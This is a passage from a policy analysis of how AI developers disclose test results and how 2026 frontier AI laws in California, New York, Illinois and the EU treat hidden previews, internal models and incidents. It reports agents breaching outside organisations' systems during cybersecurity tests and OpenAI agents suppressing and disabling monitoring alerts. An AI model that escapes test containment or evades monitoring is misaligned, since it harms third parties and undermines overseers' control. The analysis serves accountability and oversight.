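Part of the fall comes from a change in method. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that the researchers replaced some indicators and made others stricter. But companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Some also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, published in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, but did not in 2025. Openness therefore probably fell, though by less than 17 points.

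Only nine of the 100 indicators concern tests of a model's abilities and risks, so a company could describe its tests well and still get a low overall score. Wan and colleagues find that companies usually publish the results of these tests but often give too little detail about the method for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't judge how much the overlap raised the model's test scores.

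A test score also means little to outsiders if the company hasn't said how it will act on the result. Developers set this out in safety frameworks such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated 12 of these frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest with 34%, Cohere's lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could close much of the gap with practices already in use.

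These ratings cover companies' written promises, not their actions. They matter for disclosure because vague promises are hard to check. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it accepts, and most reserve the right to decide later about major steps such as a pause. Stelling and colleagues also found promises that had become weaker without a clear explanation. The weakening seems to have continued in 2026. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that in a July review, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening earlier commitments and gave no company more than a C+.

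In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publish long system cards for their main models, but the promises that make the scores meaningful have become weaker. There is no 2026 edition of the index yet to show whether openness in general has recovered.

### How much each reason can justify

Developers could withhold details of a dangerous-capability test because they might help someone misuse the model. A sample task might teach part of a method, and a report might draw attackers' attention to an ability they hadn't considered. McCaslin and colleagues accept this reason and recommend that the developer leave the sensitive details out of the report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

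The danger of misuse can justify withholding tasks, successful answers and sometimes prompts. It is a poor reason to withhold the number of tasks, the number of attempts or the margin of error, because an attacker can't use them. Anthropic says it keeps the RNA sequences unpublished for a different reason, so that models can't have seen them in training.

Here is an invented example of a report that gives away no recipe:

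> The final model, with its refusals removed, attempted 80 laboratory planning tasks five times each, with web access and two million tokens per attempt. It solved 41% on average (±9 points). Twelve specialists with eight hours per task solved 48%. Doubling the model's tokens raised its score to 43%. Two earlier versions scored 33% and 38%. We withhold the tasks because they describe dangerous work. A government institute, which was free to publish its own objections, has read the tasks and confirms that this summary is accurate.

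This names no organism, material or procedure, but readers still learn that the model came close to the specialists and that giving it more tokens hardly helped. Attackers could also learn from such a report that the model is useful, but most companies already publish a general judgement about that.

Trade secrets can justify withholding how a developer trained the model or built the software around it. They are a weaker reason for withholding results, especially those that a safety decision depends on. Anthropic, for example, concludes that AI has not doubled the pace of the company's research for a sustained period. The public version of its August risk report omits many of the measurements behind this conclusion because the company considers them sensitive. An outside assessor could check the figures and publish only whether they support the conclusion.

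Companies may also keep information private for reasons that benefit them but not the public. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that developers became more secretive about training data to gain a competitive advantage and avoid liability. They found that small open-source teams had published the training data summaries that EU law requires, while OpenAI, Google and xAI had not. Their evidence isn't about tests, but a bad test result could also be used against a company in court, which gives the company a motive to withhold it.

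A contract with an outside evaluator can protect the evaluator's material. For example, Dyno would lose a useful test if Anthropic published Dyno's sequences. But the developer helps write the contract and can insist on the right to publish overall scores. It can also disclose who may block publication, though Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI over FrontierMath initially prevented this disclosure.

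### How long companies took to report test accidents

In its September card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low" rather than "very low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Some of these tests had reached outside organisations' systems. The table covers the main cases that became public in July 2026. The dates for OpenAI come from its August technical report on the incident and from Fortune, and those for Anthropic come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

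| Company | Event | Company knew | Company disclosed it | Who went public first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | About a week after 16 July | Hugging Face, the victim, on 16 July |
| Anthropic | From April onwards | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic, a day before the press coverage |
| Google | No case publicly known | – | – | – |
| Meta | No case publicly known | – | – | – |

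OpenAI took a week after the attack to discover that its own agents were probably responsible, then only a few more days to tell the public. Better monitoring of the test could therefore have saved a week, while a duty to report accidents quickly would have saved little time.

Anthropic's three cases took longer to become public, since the tests went back to April. Without knowing when the company discovered the breaches, outsiders can't tell whether it was slow to notice them or slow to report them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, repeated the company's earlier judgement that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk and reported no new concerns of this kind in Opus 5. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed the breaches. If it already knew about them on 24 July, the card left out evidence that later helped to change the company's assessment.

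Google and Meta have reported no such accidents, but that is weak evidence that their tests stayed contained, because OpenAI took a long time to notice its own.

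## Disclosure laws and whether they reach hidden tests

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish some of the information they used to disclose voluntarily. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. These laws deal with serious dangers, not test scores in general, and most of their publication duties begin when a company makes a model available to others. Whether a law covers a hidden test therefore depends largely on how it defines making a model available.

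### Who has to report what

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice sets out how the model's maker can meet the Act's requirements, and a company that does not sign it must show compliance another way.

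| | California, SB 53 | EU AI Act and code | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ operations | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | As in California | As in California |
| For the public | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report |
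| For the authorities | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | The full report on a model, by the time it reaches the market | As in California | As in California |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What a company may withhold from the public | Trade secrets, and details that endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Sensitive commercial information, and details that would weaken safeguards | As in California | As in California |
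| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The three states also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that put someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The computing thresholds exclude many models. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter in use for each token of training text. A hypothetical model that uses 30 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations. This is about half the EU's threshold and a twentieth of California's, so the state laws would impose no duty on its maker, whatever name it used to test the model.

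California requires a developer's report on a new model to include basic facts such as its release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or escapes control. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) states that the report must also summarise the model's capabilities and limitations, but the statute lists neither. A developer can therefore leave out how its model did on a coding benchmark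 or how many private variants it tried on Arena.

Lawyers disagree about how similar the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as substantially harmonised and, in effect, a national standard. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls New York's law another unique state standard, partly because it sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The first view is more accurate for hidden tests, because all three laws define a model's release in nearly the same words.

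New York's law leaves more to the regulator. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules and consider further publication requirements, according to the bill text (New York State Senate, 2026). Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts, but it doesn't have to list models or tests.

### Informing the state without informing the public

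Large developers in California send their summaries of internal-use risk to the Office of Emergency Services, which may show them only to staff who need them. These summaries and reports of serious incidents are exempt from the state's public records law. The public gets an anonymized annual summary of incidents. California's first is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

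Under the EU's rules, officials likewise see more than users do. Companies that sign the code give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, a full report on each model with systemic risk, and the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets in it. Users may see only a summary, or nothing if publication isn't needed to assess or reduce the risk.

In Scheppele's terms, these rules can turn a secret that was deep for everyone into one that is shallow for the state but still deep for the public. This is useful when officials have the skill and power to act on what they learn, but it doesn't help a customer or researcher who wants to check a company's claims.

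Redactions are easier for the public to notice. In all three states, a developer that removes information from a required document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can do so safely, and must keep the full version for five years. But because the laws require only summaries of test results, a company can write a short summary instead of redacting a long one, and readers would then see no redaction or explanation.

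Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit requirement as a move from transparency to verification. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the engrossed bill from before the governor signed it, bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer. It lets them see unredacted documents, but the developer may stop them from taking notes or copies.

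The auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, but does not have to repeat any tests. The company then publishes a redacted version of the audit report and sends the state the same version. An auditor could still discover that a company had left a required test out of its public report, which readers could not learn from that report.

### A code-named preview

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". New York uses the same exclusion, and the Illinois bill adds "researching". A developer has to publish its report by the time it deploys a new model, so whether a public preview needs one depends on the preview's primary purpose.

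A trial on Arena fits the exclusion fairly well, because visitors come to compare answers and the maker wants their votes. A stealth model on OpenRouter is harder to classify. The maker wants feedback, and OpenRouter's contract lists training, evaluation and improvement as the permitted uses of people's data. But programmers use the model for their own work, and a model that handles millions of requests over several weeks looks much like an ordinary free service. The statute does not specify whether the maker's purpose or the user's purpose counts, or how to weigh evaluation against publicity.

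Whether a stealth release counts as deployment also determines whether the developer can remain anonymous. The required report must name the developer's website and appear on it. If a stealth release counts, the company must therefore announce a new model under its own name by the first day of the trial. It might leave the code name out of the report, but readers could easily connect a new report with a new mystery model.

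California has no obvious way to settle soon whether a company may preview a covered model anonymously. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but this duty does not cover the definition of "deploy". In New York, the new office could address the question in its rules. Until a regulator or court settles it, companies that want to run such previews and their critics both have plausible arguments.

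The EU's wording is less favourable to the company. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A company therefore can't claim the exemption merely by calling a public preview a test.

Losing the exemption doesn't by itself mean that the model is on the market. The Act defines real-world testing as the temporary testing of an AI *system*, meaning a product built on a model, for its intended purpose. Such a test doesn't count as a market release if it meets the conditions that Article 60 sets for certain high-risk systems. These include a plan approved by the authorities and, with narrow exceptions, the informed consent of the people involved. The rules suit a trial of recruitment software better than a preview of a general-purpose model.

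Under the EU AI Act, a company makes a model available on the market by supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not it charges. A free preview of a stealth model that is open to European programmers probably meets this definition, since the company is preparing a commercial product. If so, the company must have its documentation ready when the trial starts. It could give the AI Office its name and full report and still test the model in public under a code name, because the Act doesn't generally require it to publish that report.

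### A silent change for some users

A company that switches 1% of its customers to a new model makes that model available to third parties. SB 53 sets no minimum number of users, so the small size of the trial doesn't exempt it. The company could argue, as with a stealth trial, that its main purpose is to evaluate the model. That argument is weaker here because the customers came to use a finished product, often one they pay for, and don't know they are evaluating anything. However, SB 53's exclusion for evaluation doesn't explicitly require them to know.

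Even if the switch counts as deployment, the company must produce a report only for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. SB 53 largely lets developers decide which changes are substantial, though they must explain in their frameworks how they decide. Similarly, a company must publish and justify any "material modification" to its framework within 30 days, but DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define the term.

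For example, suppose a company gives some users a model with the same weights but more time to reason. It may be much better at difficult tasks, yet the company could treat it as the same model. That would be harder to defend if the users got a newly trained model. In either case, SB 53 doesn't require the company to tell individual users which model answered them. The company could satisfy the law by publishing a report on its website, without telling users they were in a test.

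In the EU, a new general-purpose model reaches the market when the company first supplies it through its product, even to a small group. An updated version of a model already on the market may fall under the existing documentation, which the company must keep up to date. The consent rules for real-world tests don't generally help chatbot users, because they were written for high-risk systems. Data protection and consumer law may give users other rights, but neither imposes a general duty to announce every change of model.

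### A model used only inside the company

California requires no public report on a model that a company keeps for its own staff, because no third party receives it. An earlier version of New York's bill, also published by the New York State Senate, defined "deploy" as using a frontier model or making it available to others, with exceptions for training and evaluation. The final version no longer counts a company's own use. A model that writes code for its maker's engineers can therefore remain unknown to the public under all three state laws.

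California's emergency office may learn about a hidden test, because large developers must send it a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule, whereas in New York the regulator has to agree to the change. The law does not define "internal use". A company might argue that an engineer who works with the model is using it, but that a researcher who runs it through a cybersecurity test is not. The distinction matters because a test can itself be dangerous, as OpenAI's was in July 2026.

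The EU's rules are better than California's at reaching anonymous previews, but they reach fewer of the models that never leave the company. According to a recital to the AI Act, which helps to interpret the rules but isn't binding, a model used purely for internal processes is not on the market unless those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights. A company whose model writes much of the software it sells may find it hard to claim that its use is purely internal. If a model only does research, however, California's officials may receive a risk summary when the AI Office receives nothing.

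SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. If developers' voluntary agreements with CAISI count as such contracts and forbid the release of a finding from a government test, a company could leave that finding out of its report. But the law also requires large developers to summarise the involvement of "third-party evaluators". If that term includes government agencies, a company may have to reveal that a review took place unless secrecy rules prevent it. The statute doesn't specify whether the agreements count as contracts or whether the term includes government agencies.

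### When a test goes wrong

California requires a report for four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control, count only if someone is injured or killed. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to bring out that behaviour doesn't count. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause harm.

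The break-in at Hugging Face fits this definition poorly. It caused no known injuries, and nobody has estimated the damage at close to $1 billion. It could count under the fourth category if the agents deceived OpenAI, but breaking out of a closed environment isn't necessarily deception. The exclusion for tests might not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to attack computers, not their willingness to deceive it. OpenAI announced the incident a day after it identified its agents as the likely attackers, well within California's 15-day limit.

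In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the state's complaint as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). This resembles the fourth category more closely than the earlier case does, but whether it qualifies still depends on whether the agents used deception and how much danger they created. If OpenAI also filed a report with the emergency office, that report is confidential.

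### Employees who know about a test

SB 53 also bars developers from making or enforcing a contract that stops a "covered employee" from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. A nondisclosure agreement can still protect a model's design, but it can't block such a report.

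The law also protects these employees from retaliation. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a violation, but an outside evaluator who isn't an employee may have no protection under SB 53. The new rules don't cover disclosures to journalists. They also wouldn't help someone who wanted to reveal that a company had tested 27 chatbots on Arena, since that is neither a catastrophic risk nor a violation of SB 53. An employee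 who saw the company omit a dangerous result from its required report would have a much better case.

Legal protection could matter for internal tests even if it made employees only slightly more likely to report them. If it raised each person's yearly chance of reporting from 1% to 2%, the chance that a test known to 20 people stays secret for two years would fall from 67% to 45%. But the report may go only to officials, who have to keep it out of public records.

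Illinois has copied most of these rules, while New York's act has no whistleblower section. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers violations of the AI Act. The directive also protects contractors and, under certain conditions, people who go to the press. Companies can't remove its protections by contract.

### What has changed since January 2026

There is still little public evidence about compliance because much of the reporting is confidential. The emergency office has not yet published its first annual summary, and Illinois's audits are more than a year away. Anthropic and OpenAI publish system cards that can serve as the required reports, but both companies published such cards before SB 53 took effect. The California legislature also noted that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. The existence of these documents therefore doesn't show that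 the law changed what companies do.

The law makes it harder to skip a report. A company can no longer just declare that a model isn't a frontier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, because that classification now depends on how much computing was used to train the model. Outsiders usually can't check that amount, but a state investigator could ask for the records.

Experience in Europe gives some reason for doubt. Blankvoort and colleagues documented missing training data summaries, which shows that large developers don't always publish what the law requires, though test reports fall under a different duty.

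California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken the most visible enforcement action. He subpoenaed OpenAI after opening an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and said he was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November 2026. His office says the full extent of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

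Press accounts of the lawsuit describe claims under older laws on public nuisance and unfair competition and do not mention SB 53. AP reports that the state wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices at issue. Such an order could cost the company far more than SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI replied that it had been open about the incident and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found. No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

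The case is better evidence that states will investigate a dangerous test than that the new disclosure law works, because Hugging Face made the attack public before any state official acted. Bonta would have had much less reason to investigate a test that harmed nobody outside the company.

### Whether a duty to publish discourages testing

A company that has to publish bad results may prefer not to look for them. Suppose a test is worth *v* to the company, costs *c* to run and has a further expected cost of *d* from the results becoming public. Without a duty to test, the company gains from running it only if *v* > *c* + *d*. A duty to publish raises *d*, so it can lead the company to skip useful tests.

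Lawmakers can respond by requiring the test as well. If the penalty for skipping it is *F*, and the state would discover the violation with probability *q*, the company gains from testing when *v* + *qF* > *c* + *d*. With California's maximum penalty of $1 million and a 10% chance of discovery, the requirement adds only $100,000 to the left side. Even the smallest company in the "large" category earns about $1.4 million a day, so a delayed release could easily cost it more than the expected penalty.

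SB 53 requires testing only indirectly. A large developer must write a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A company therefore can't promise a test and quietly skip it, but it can promise less. The required report covers only assessments made under the framework, so extra tests can stay unpublished. Companies then have less reason to avoid extra tests, but they can also disclose results selectively. The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk would cover some omissions, such as calling a model harmless without disclosing a test that showed the opposite.

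The EU answers the objection more directly, because its AI Act requires makers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. A company can't avoid a bad result by doing no tests. It could still test in ways that don't bring out everything the model can do and honestly report a reassuring score, so officials have to examine how the company tested as well as whether it did.

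Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without holding back a valuable technology. Starting with disclosure is reasonable while nobody agrees on the right tests, but it works only if companies report enough detail to show which tests are useful. Under the present rules, California could learn more by asking developers to list every catastrophic-risk assessment they ran on a released model, including those outside their frameworks, and to give the sensitive results to the state in confidence.
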